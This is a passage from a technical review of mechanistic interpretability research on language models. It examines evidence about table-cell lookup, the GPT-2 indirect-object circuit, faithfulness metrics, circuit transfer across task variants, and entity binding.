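Steering gives better evidence that the model uses column position, because it changes the answer. In layers 17 to 23, the researchers added multiples of the average step between neighbouring headers to the vectors at the header and the token just before it. In the example, moving the vector for "hobby" two steps to the right should make the model take Alice's hobby from the score column and answer 82.

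With multiples of this single step, the effect peaked at 0.617 in Qwen3-4B and at between 0.847 and 0.891 in the other four models. The effect also varied with distance. When the researchers computed a separate vector for each shift, the effect was 0.197 for moving one column to the right, 0.454 for two and 1.079 for four. So the vectors push the answer in the intended direction, but shifts of a single column close only about a fifth of the gap. The paper reports no comparison with random vectors of the same size.

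The researchers then tested whether shifts add up. If the model represents column numbers at equal steps along a straight line, the vector for a one-column shift plus the vector for a three-column shift should work like the vector for a four-column shift. The sum scored 1.169 and two shifts of two columns scored 1.238, compared with 1.079 for the four-column vector computed directly. Shifts to the left also gave similar scores, with 0.357 for two shifts of two columns and 0.367 for the direct vector.

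Some of this agreement probably comes from the way they computed the vectors. Suppose the headers in a table have vectors h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. The three neighbouring steps add up to

(h₂ − h₁) + (h₃ − h₂) + (h₄ − h₃) = h₄ − h₁

The average step is therefore a third of the difference between the last header and the first, because the headers in between cancel out, even if they lie on a curve. Averages over longer shifts cancel in a similar way, and all of these averages tend to point from the left side of the table to the right. Two such vectors can add up neatly even if the columns don't lie on a straight line. This affects the claim about a linear space of column numbers, but not the finding that a vector moves the answer.

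### Passing the value to the end

Once the model has found 82, it has to move the value to the last position in the prompt, where it produces the answer. To study this stage, the researchers changed both the row and the column in the question and patched each attention head at the last position. Heads with a positive effect became common from layer 24 on. Three of them attended substantially to the target cell in more than 70 per cent of the prompts, so they appear to copy the value.

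The paper also reports that, from layer 24 on, patching the residual stream has a negligible effect at every position. This cannot be true of the last position, because the answer depends entirely on the vector there. The finding makes sense if it refers only to earlier positions, because by layer 24 the last position already contains the information needed for the answer, and changing the table or the question no longer affects it.

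The evidence for the three copying heads is where they attend and how much patching them helps. The researchers did not remove the heads to test whether the model needs them. In Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the five models, the scale for single-head effects runs only to about 0.006, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 in the smaller models. It may spread this work over many heads, which would make it harder to identify the ones that matter.

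*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) supports the general order of the stages. It reports that, across 16 models, early layers encode the table broadly, middle layers pick out the cells relevant to the question, and late layers strengthen that content for the answer. It does not specifically support the idea that models count bars.

### Asking for several cells

Zhang and colleagues then asked about several cells at once. They kept the same 500 tables and changed only the questions, which now named 2 to 11 rows in one column or 2 to 11 columns in one row. For example, the answer to "What are the scores of Alice and Carla?" is 82 and 91.

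The researchers also tested questions about several rows, removing the same 20 row heads they had found using single-cell questions. Accuracy fell from 81.8 to 0.4 per cent. In 38.4 per cent of all cases, a correct answer turned into values from the wrong rows or a repetition of the row names. The model therefore needs many of the same heads for both kinds of question, and this result does not rely on patching or on the rotary score. However, the paper gives no figure for removing random heads in this test, and longer answers have more chances to go wrong.

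The size of the drop adds little to the single-cell result. Without the row heads, the model found a single cell 5.2 per cent of the time. If it had the same chance with each cell independently, it would get two right about 0.3 per cent of the time (0.052² ≈ 0.003), close to the observed 0.4 per cent, and longer lists even less often.

The evidence is weaker for questions about several columns, because the researchers did not remove any heads. They calculated the rotary score again for the 20 heads they had selected, and found high values at all the columns in the question. But they again inserted the column numbers as positions, so a diagonal would be likely even if the heads played no part in finding the columns. In Qwen2.5-32B the scores range only from about 0.08 to 0.13, so even the largest difference between two columns would change their relative attention by only about 5 per cent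 in a typical head.

The experiments do not establish the paper's further conclusion that the model finds all the cells in parallel, in a single pass through its layers. An answer such as "82, 91" takes several passes, one for each token. The model could look up Alice's score in one pass and Carla's in a later one, using the same heads each time. Removing those heads would then ruin both lookups, just as it would if they happened in parallel. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers would have to check whether the model has located Carla's score before it writes Alice's.

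## Whether the explanation is right for the task itself

The argument from a minimal task to a broader capability assumes that the explanation is true of the task as tested. The best place to examine this assumption is the explanation of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, because it has had more scrutiny than most. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this circuit the most studied in the literature on language models.

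### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of the prompts. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other name.

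A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the attention heads do roughly this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads supply the same signal by another route.
2. At the final "to", inhibition heads pick up this signal from the second "John" and pass it to the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to both mentions of John.
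3. The name-mover heads, also at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to, and backup heads that copy the name if the usual name movers are missing.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the logits using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This separates a head's direct effects from its effects through other heads.

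### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. To run a circuit C on its own, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that have the same grammar but mention three different names. Because no name is repeated in those prompts, the averages contain no information about the answer. F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference on the original task, and F(M) is the whole model's.

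The measure of faithfulness was the gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

Faithfulness alone can't show that a circuit is the whole story. If a model solves a task by two separate routes, either of which is enough, a circuit with only one of them is still faithful. A complete circuit contains everything the model uses, so it should continue to match the model when researchers remove the same set of heads K from both:

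|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every K

There were far too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. This matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence, and here a high number is bad.

A minimal circuit has no idle parts. For each head v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v important:

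|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large for some K

Every head in the circuit passed, but with an effect as small as 1 per cent of the original logit difference in some cases.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still lack important parts. When the researchers left out the backup and negative heads, the simpler circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, no worse than the full circuit's. But removing parts at random revealed much more easily that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The backup heads matter a great deal because they can compensate for the loss of the name movers. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

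The explanation also covers only attention heads. GPT-2 small could still do the task with any one MLP block after the first removed, but not with all of them removed. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs for later work.

### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the same indirect-object circuit in several ways. The score rose substantially when they ablated individual connections between components instead of whole heads. It fell when they filled in values from a single three-name prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The combination that best fits the original hypothesis gave a median well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit alone favoured "Mary" more strongly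 than the whole model did.

The score even depends on whether one averages the logit differences first or calculates a percentage for each prompt first. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5), or 89 per cent. Calculating each percentage first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on their data. The averages also hide wide variation between single prompts, a few of which scored tens of thousands of per cent.

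Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, if the explanation names particular connections, researchers should ablate connections. Other choices depend on what researchers count as part of the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a small transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the letters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero removes the positions, so by that test the connection is necessary. Both results are correct, and which one to use depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

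The same applies to indirect object identification. Zero ablation would also pick out the components that detect that a name should come next, whereas averaging over prompts that also call for a name preserves that information and so leaves those components out. Zhang and colleagues set their row heads to zero, so the collapse they observed in cell location may partly reflect the loss of something every table question needs.

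*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines small groups of neurons in language models from three families. It reports that zero ablation and replacing activations with values from other prompts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria like these into statistical tests. Their three strict tests describe an ideal circuit:

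- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit and assume to be useless.

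They applied the tests to six published circuits, two of them from compiled programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be a reasonable explanation. If its logit difference were always 0.01 below the model's, it would fail because it would never score higher than the model, yet few people would object to it as an explanation. Passing the equivalence or independence test can also be weak evidence, since a test with too few prompts may miss a real difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

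In the minimality tests, about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who showed that each head matters in at least one removal test, because a head can be useful even if some of its connections are not.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones and found that the indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. They conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

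Their results also cast doubt on measuring a circuit by the damage from removing it. When they filled in values from corrupted prompts, ablating the indirect-object circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test might not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network.

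Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for an indirect-object circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96 of them. When the researchers set all other connections to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. The overlap is small, but about twice the roughly 46 connections that random sets of those sizes would be expected to share.

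The circuits differ partly because they only had to be accurate, which requires "Mary" to score higher than "John" by any margin. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this goal with the stricter one of matching the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The least similar pair of circuits under each goal shared 6 per cent of their combined connections for accuracy and 34 per cent for the stricter goal.

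They also ran their search 20 times with the penalty. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone still gave the right name more than 90 per cent of the time, so the circuits shared a working core. The researchers then reduced this core to three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. This circuit was right 86.7 per cent of the time, yet removing any one of its connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher.

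The attention head in this circuit is head 7 in layer 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as a negative name mover. The three connections supply nothing to direct the head's attention, so it should attend evenly to the whole prompt. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. This is a plausible explanation for why the circuit gives the right answer on its own. In the full model, the same head attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. If this explanation is right, a circuit can do the task on its own by a method the model does not use.

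Chen and colleagues don't think their results discredit the search for circuits. They still regard the circuits as causally relevant, but see each as one of many that can do the task. This may be a bigger problem for some behaviours than others, since *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident.

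### Three claims about a component

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing three claims about a component: that it is needed, that it carries some information, and that it performs the computation. For example, the cable between a calculator's processor and its display is needed and carries the answer, but it does no arithmetic.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What may still be false |
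|---|---|---|
| The component is needed | Ablating it does more harm than ablating random components | It does the job that its label suggests |
| It carries the information | A probe can read the information, and patching shows that it affects the answer | It worked out the information itself |
| It performs the computation | Changing its input changes its output as the proposed rule predicts, including on new prompts | It is the only component that does so |

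Wang and colleagues tested the third claim for parts of their circuit. They calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This is good evidence that name movers copy names, and it does not depend on the faithfulness score.

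The researchers also tested what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Altering the signal for the position of the first "John" reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The heads therefore seem to pass on the name's position rather than the name. The researchers acknowledge skipping some further checks on how these heads produce the signal.

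### Carrying a computation into another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined whether evidence for the first two claims also supports a strong version of the third. If a head tells the model which computation to perform, its output should be able to bring that computation to a different prompt. Quirke used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and five families of questions: arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The experiment had four steps:

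1. Ablate each attention head and select up to five that matter most for one family of questions compared with the others.
2. Train simple classifiers to read the kind of question from the outputs of those heads.
3. Ablate a head, restore its normal output only at the tokens of the prompt, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Copy the head's output from one prompt into another that asks for the opposite computation.

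The early steps mostly succeeded. With a set of factual questions counted as a sixth family, there were 18 combinations of model and family. In 13 of them, a set of heads mattered clearly more for that family than for the others. Classifiers could tell the families apart with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy.

For the last step, suppose the target prompt asks what time it is three hours before 2:00, and the source prompt asks what time it is three hours after 2:00. If the head carries the instruction to add, copying its output should change the answer from 11:00 to 5:00. But 5:00 might also become more likely for other reasons, so Quirke used four controls:

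- The source asks for the same computation as the target but has different details. A similar effect here would mean that the head carries general context.
- The source asks for a different computation but has the same answer as the target. Movement here would suggest that the patch is affecting the answer by some route other than the choice of computation.
- The target receives its own activation. This should have almost no effect, and shows whether the patching itself disturbs the model.
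- The target receives a random change of the same size.

To count as a success, the patch had to do more than the controls and change which answer came first.

On the clock questions in Qwen, removing the five selected heads cut the right answer's probability to about 15 per cent of its former value. Restoring the most important head at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it. Copying that head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. But the rise was larger, at 1.338, when the source and target questions required the same computation. The head was moving something about the source prompt in general, and there was no sign that it moved addition in particular.

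Quirke reports eight cases in which restoring the prompt tokens repaired most of the damage. All eight failed the transfer test:

| Model | Questions | Heads patched | Damage repaired | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Clock times | One | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama | Digits | One | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama | Comparison | One | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama | Comparison | A different one | 104% | −0.02 |
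| Mistral | Dates | One | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral | Dates | Five | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral | Comparison | One | 95% | Similar to controls |
| Mistral | Comparison | Five | 83% | Similar to controls |

The eight cases are not independent, because they come from only five combinations of model and family, and each set of five heads includes the head tested alone. Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations. Two of the heads tested alone are in the first layer, where a head can only combine the tokens' initial vectors, so they were unlikely from the start to hold a decision about what to compute.

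It is also unclear whether the method could have detected a transferable computation. In Qwen, adding a vector known to represent a task raised success from 26.7 to 80 per cent when the prompt did not say what to do. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, a condition much closer to the main experiment. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer three times on addition and subtraction. In one run, the model developed a compact internal state that could override the prompt's instruction. Adding the corresponding vector raised success from 4 to 94 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the best random control. The other two runs did not produce a state strong enough to test.

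The results show that a head can be needed, contain readable information and repair the damage from its own removal without carrying the computation that its label suggests. They do not show that these models lack a portable instruction to add or subtract, or that the heads compute nothing. A name mover, for example, performs part of the indirect-object task, but copying its output into another sentence would transfer "Mary" and not the rule for choosing her.

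### One mechanism in many circuits

The best defence of circuit analysis is that an explanation is about what the model computes, so it can be right even if researchers disagree about which connections to list. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must continue with "D". They varied only how common the words were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

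The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found in only one also helped with the other kind of word. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare words also worked, so the model seems to process both in the same way.

The circuits may have differed because of the search method, which goes through the connections and drops each one whose removal barely changes the output. If two connections carry the same information, the search can drop either of them but not both, and a small difference in the data can determine which one stays. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules relied on different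 components and found that the tests distinguished them.

This defence is convincing for the copying task but may not apply to many others. When Rai and colleagues compared circuits for variants of the same task, only 43 of 136 pairs worked in both directions. And if the three-connection circuit in GPT-2 works as suggested above, circuits for the same task can also use different methods.

The defence protects the algorithm but not the list of parts, which researchers need to find out whether other tasks use the same mechanism. Counting whole heads and MLP blocks makes the list more stable, but Li and Subramani found that such circuits are much the same for unrelated tasks.

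The best support for an algorithm may therefore come from predictions that don't depend on the list of heads. Wang and colleagues expected a second mention of "Mary" to confuse GPT-2 small, and its error rate rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, although they admit that one could have thought of this test without the circuit. The extra bars in the table study also support the claim that Qwen3-4B counts columns, whichever heads do the counting. The claim that 20 particular heads match row names depends much more on how the researchers chose and ablated those heads.

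## Whether it holds when the same task is put differently

An explanation can be true of the prompts in an experiment and still fail when someone rewords the question, changes the kind of names in it or lengthens the list. A claim about how GPT-2 small finds an indirect object, or how Qwen3-4B finds a table cell, therefore needs evidence from several versions of the task.

### Mentioning Mary again

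Wang and colleagues found an indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and their published algorithm for it crosses out any repeated name. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on prompts that this algorithm cannot solve. They inserted "Mary was happy" after the opening clause about going to the store. The prompt still ends with "John gave a drink to" and the right answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so the algorithm crosses out both.

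They then added "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times and John twice. If the model suppresses the most repeated name, it should now answer "John". The table gives the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" for 200 prompts of each kind.

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
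| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The full model still gave the right name a higher probability, but by a smaller margin with each added mention. With two mentions, "Mary" was about eight times as probable as "John", and with three, about three and a half times. The circuit on its own barely got worse, which is odd because the algorithm it is supposed to carry out fails on these prompts.

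Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers run a circuit on its own, which is to replace everything outside it with averages. In the original circuit, the duplicate-token heads receive input only from the second "John", because no other position mattered much on the original prompts. The second "Mary" is now also a repeat, but the averaging removes that signal, so the procedure in effect makes the circuit suppress "John" every time. In the full model, one of the inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

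The researchers looked for new circuits to find out what the full model does. The circuits they found contain the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections, plus 10 more for each extra mention of Mary. These circuits reproduced 77 and 79 per cent of the model's logit difference. The added connections make the circuits worse at the task because they lead the inhibition heads to suppress Mary too, but the full model has the same weakness.

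The researchers conclude that circuits may be more flexible and general than people had thought. The reuse of connections is partly a result of their method, because they started from the original circuit and added to it. But they also searched all the heads again by path patching, and the same name movers and inhibition heads stood out.

Another reading of the result is that the original description was incomplete. "Cross out the repeated name" doesn't specify what happens when two names are repeated, and none of the original prompts repeated both. GPT-2 small evidently has some way of choosing between them. It does better when Mary is the first name in the prompt, and a head in layer 2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, but the researchers leave the details to future work. A simple substitute such as "suppress the name mentioned last" gives "Mary" on all three kinds of prompt,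 but it doesn't explain why the preference for "Mary" weakens as that name is repeated more often.

The two readings are compatible, because one concerns the list of heads, which carried over to the new prompts, and the other concerns the algorithm, which, as stated, did not. The opposite happened in the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, where the circuits looked different but the mechanism was the same. The incomplete algorithm is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to predict how the model will answer a new prompt.

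### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Rai and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, answering questions about which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. Some variants changed the size of the problem, for example from two people to three. Others changed the wording or replaced names with labels such as "Person X". Eight of the box variants used lists of eight objects and differed only in the position of the object asked about.

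For each variant, the researchers searched for a circuit using 600 prompts and kept the top 5 per cent of the model's connections. They then took pairs of variants that differed in one respect and ran each circuit on the other variant's test prompts. The shortfall in faithfulness when a circuit moves from variant i to variant j is

Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here f is faithfulness, Cᵢ is the circuit found on variant i, and Dⱼ is the set of test prompts for variant j. A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than the noise from the choice of test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points. Across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 136 pairs:

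| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Fails both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In fewer than a third of the pairs, both circuits remained faithful on the other variant. The success rate was higher for single transfers, at 172 of 272, or 63 per cent.

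In all three models, circuits failed to transfer between prompts with names and prompts with labels, in either direction. In a typical labelled prompt, Person X and Person Y go to the store, and the model has to complete "Person X gave a drink to Person" with "Y". GPT-2 small got 99.8 per cent of these right, about the same as with ordinary names. But the circuit found on names reproduced only 56 per cent of the model's logit difference on the labelled prompts, compared with 83 per cent for the circuit found on labels. The model's accuracy alone would not have suggested a change.

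The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret because they include both very small and very large failures. In both addition pairs, the shortfall was at most about 3 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for last-box questions scored 0.93 on them.

A one-way result can also come from a poor search. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit the researchers found for lists of three boxes scored only 0.41 on three-box prompts, while the circuit for lists of eight scored 1.55 on the same prompts. The model may use the same mechanism for both lengths, and the search on three-box lists may have missed much of it.

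The score of 1.55 also shows that the test is lenient towards circuits that exceed the full model, because it counts only shortfalls. By this standard the original indirect-object circuit would pass on the prompts with extra mentions of Mary, even though it reached 259 per cent of the model's logit difference there for the wrong reason. The figure of 43 could therefore be too high as well as too low.

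Rai and colleagues put most weight on the seven pairs that failed in both directions. These were the three involving labels, one other indirect-object pair in Llama, and three pairs of box questions that each involve the last box. Some of the shortfalls were only slightly above the noise level. In one direction the shortfall was 5.9 points against a noise level of 5.3, which does not include variation from drawing a different 600 prompts for the search.

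### How much the circuits overlap

The researchers also compared the lists of connections, using Jaccard similarity:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, 0.55 for pairs that worked one way and 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways. Two circuits of equal size share about 62 per cent of their connections at an overlap of 0.45, and about 71 per cent at 0.55.

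Two random sets of this size would have a similarity of 0.026, so even the circuits that failed both ways have much in common. But two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant had a similarity of only 0.58. An overlap of 0.55 is thus close to what one gets by repeating the search without changing the task, and a researcher can't tell from it whether a circuit will transfer.

Overlap is more informative when the variants form a series. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring boxes had similarities of 0.60 to 0.76, and similarity fell steadily as the boxes got further apart, to 0.41 between the first and last. This looks more like a gradual shift along the list than a switch between two separate mechanisms.

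### Grouping prompts by mechanism

The usual search averages the importance of each connection over all the prompts and returns one circuit, even if the prompts need several. Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts first. Their method has four steps:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every connection matters, and keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 per cent of the total.
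2. Compress each prompt's list of connections to 20 numbers.
3. Group the prompts whose numbers are similar.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each group.

When the researchers mixed different tasks in one dataset, the method produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, it put all the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99 per cent of the box prompts in groups dominated by their own variant, compared with 50 per cent expected from random grouping.

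Prompts with names and prompts with labels look different on the surface, so separating them is not yet evidence of different mechanisms. A better check is whether the groups' circuits work on different prompts. They clearly did in four of the seven cases, but circuits from random groups also did in two of the seven. For pairs that worked in one or both directions, the grouping method was not consistently better than random grouping. It also tended to split the single-task datasets into too many groups, so the researchers set the number. At present the method can suggest where to look for a second mechanism, but a researcher still has to confirm that there is one.

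### Circuit stability

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* proposes a measure of how much a model's circuit changes across a task. It gives every connection e an importance score instead of deciding whether the connection is in the circuit or not:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

L is a measure of performance on the task. To compare two subtasks, one ranks all the connections by importance for each and calculates the correlation K between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A model is circuit stable at level ε if

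average K(cₛ, cₛ′) > ε

for two subtasks s and s′ drawn at random, and if this holds for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers. One could divide addition by the number of digits, for example, or by whether the sum requires carrying.

The paper applies this to addition in Gemma 2 2B. The two numbers each had one to eight digits, giving 64 subtasks. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families, while lowering the threshold to 0.4 put all 64 in a single family. At the 0.6 threshold, sums with a longer first number mostly fell into a different family from sums with a longer second number. A model with a general method for addition should do equally well on both, because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum, but Gemma's accuracy differed by more than 20 per cent in some cases.

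A change of circuit is a warning sign only if the task calls for the same method throughout, and the researcher has to know in advance whether it does. In logical expressions that contain only "not", brackets never change the answer. The small model phi-1.5 nevertheless used different circuits with and without them, and adding brackets lowered its performance by 40 per cent. Brackets can matter once an expression also contains "and". For example, "not True and False" is false, while "not (True and False)" is true. The circuits differed for these expressions too, but performance held up.

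The link to generalization is so far a correlation in a few models and tasks. The paper also acknowledges that two different rankings may correspond to the same algorithm. It treats this as an advantage of the measure, arguing that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalize better. That may be reasonable for predicting performance, but because different rankings can reflect the same algorithm, low stability does not refute an explanation of how the model does the task.

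### When the list gets longer

Sometimes a change in size alone changes the explanation. The best example is binding, which is how a model keeps track of which item belongs to which person in a prompt. This is similar to finding a cell in a table, but without a grid.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told a model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model adds one abstract tag to its vectors for Alice and France, and another to its vectors for Bob and Thailand. To answer the question, the model finds the country with the same tag as Bob.

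To test this, they averaged the difference between the vectors for countries in second place and countries in first place. The countries should cancel out, leaving the difference between the two tags. If so, adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap their tags. In a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, this cut accuracy from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the tags on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent. The theory predicts this, because each person then matches the original country again. Using random vectors instead barely changed accuracy.

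This evidence is unusually clean, but it comes from lists of two pairs, where every pair is either first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups and found that models track position well at the two ends and poorly in the middle.

They distinguish three ways of retrieving an item: by its place in the list, by the name it belongs to (the lexical mechanism), and by a pointer to the item itself (the reflexive mechanism). To separate them, they patched between prompts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer. The first prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The second reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the second prompt into the first, just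 before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. There are four possible results:

- "Jam" means that the copied information was a position. Ann is second in the second prompt, and the second item in the first prompt is jam.
- "Ale" means that it was the name "Ann", because ale is what Ann loves in the first prompt.
- "Pie" means that it was a pointer to pie, the answer to the second prompt.
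- "Tea" means that the patch had no effect.

With 20 groups in the list, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end, but it determined the answer in only about 20 per cent of cases in the middle. Many of the other answers were items close to the right position, as if the model had located the position only roughly. The researchers repeated the test in two models with every list length from 3 to 20, and position became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. The difference between their models and the one Feng and Steinhardt used therefore does not fully explain the change.

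The 20 per cent figure comes from prompts in which the researchers made the position, the name and the pointer lead to different items. In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same item. When the researchers made position agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the item those two shared.

The order of the words determines which of the other mechanisms helps. If the prompt contains "Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves, the vector at "tea" can include the name "Tim", so the model can search by name. If the question is who loves tea, the model can't search the same way, because information can't travel backwards from "tea" to "Tim". The model then relies more on a pointer to "Tim" that it has stored at "tea".

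Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of item i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The first term is a bell curve centred on the position i_P, and its width σ varies along the list. The other two terms add a fixed amount to the item that the name leads to, i_L, and to the item that the pointer leads to, i_R. Their weights can differ from place to place in the list. The researchers fitted the formula to patched runs of Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups and compared its predictions with the model's probabilities on held-out combinations. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical:

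| Account | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Exact position only | 0.44 |
| Every item equally likely | 0.50 |
| Name and pointer, no position | 0.67 |
| Approximate position only | 0.76 |
| Approximate position, name and pointer | 0.95 |

An account based on exact position does worse than assuming that the model picks at random. Allowing the position to be approximate fixes much of the problem, raising agreement from 0.44 to 0.76 before the name or the pointer is added. So position does matter, as the earlier account claimed, but short lists made that account look more precise and complete than it is.

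Other changes mattered much less. The researchers got the same pattern when they randomly varied the phrasing among 12 versions of each statement, such as "is stored in box A" and "ended up in box A". Adding irrelevant sentences between the statements also made little difference when there were fewer of them. With about 10,000 tokens of padding, the name had less influence, and information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item.

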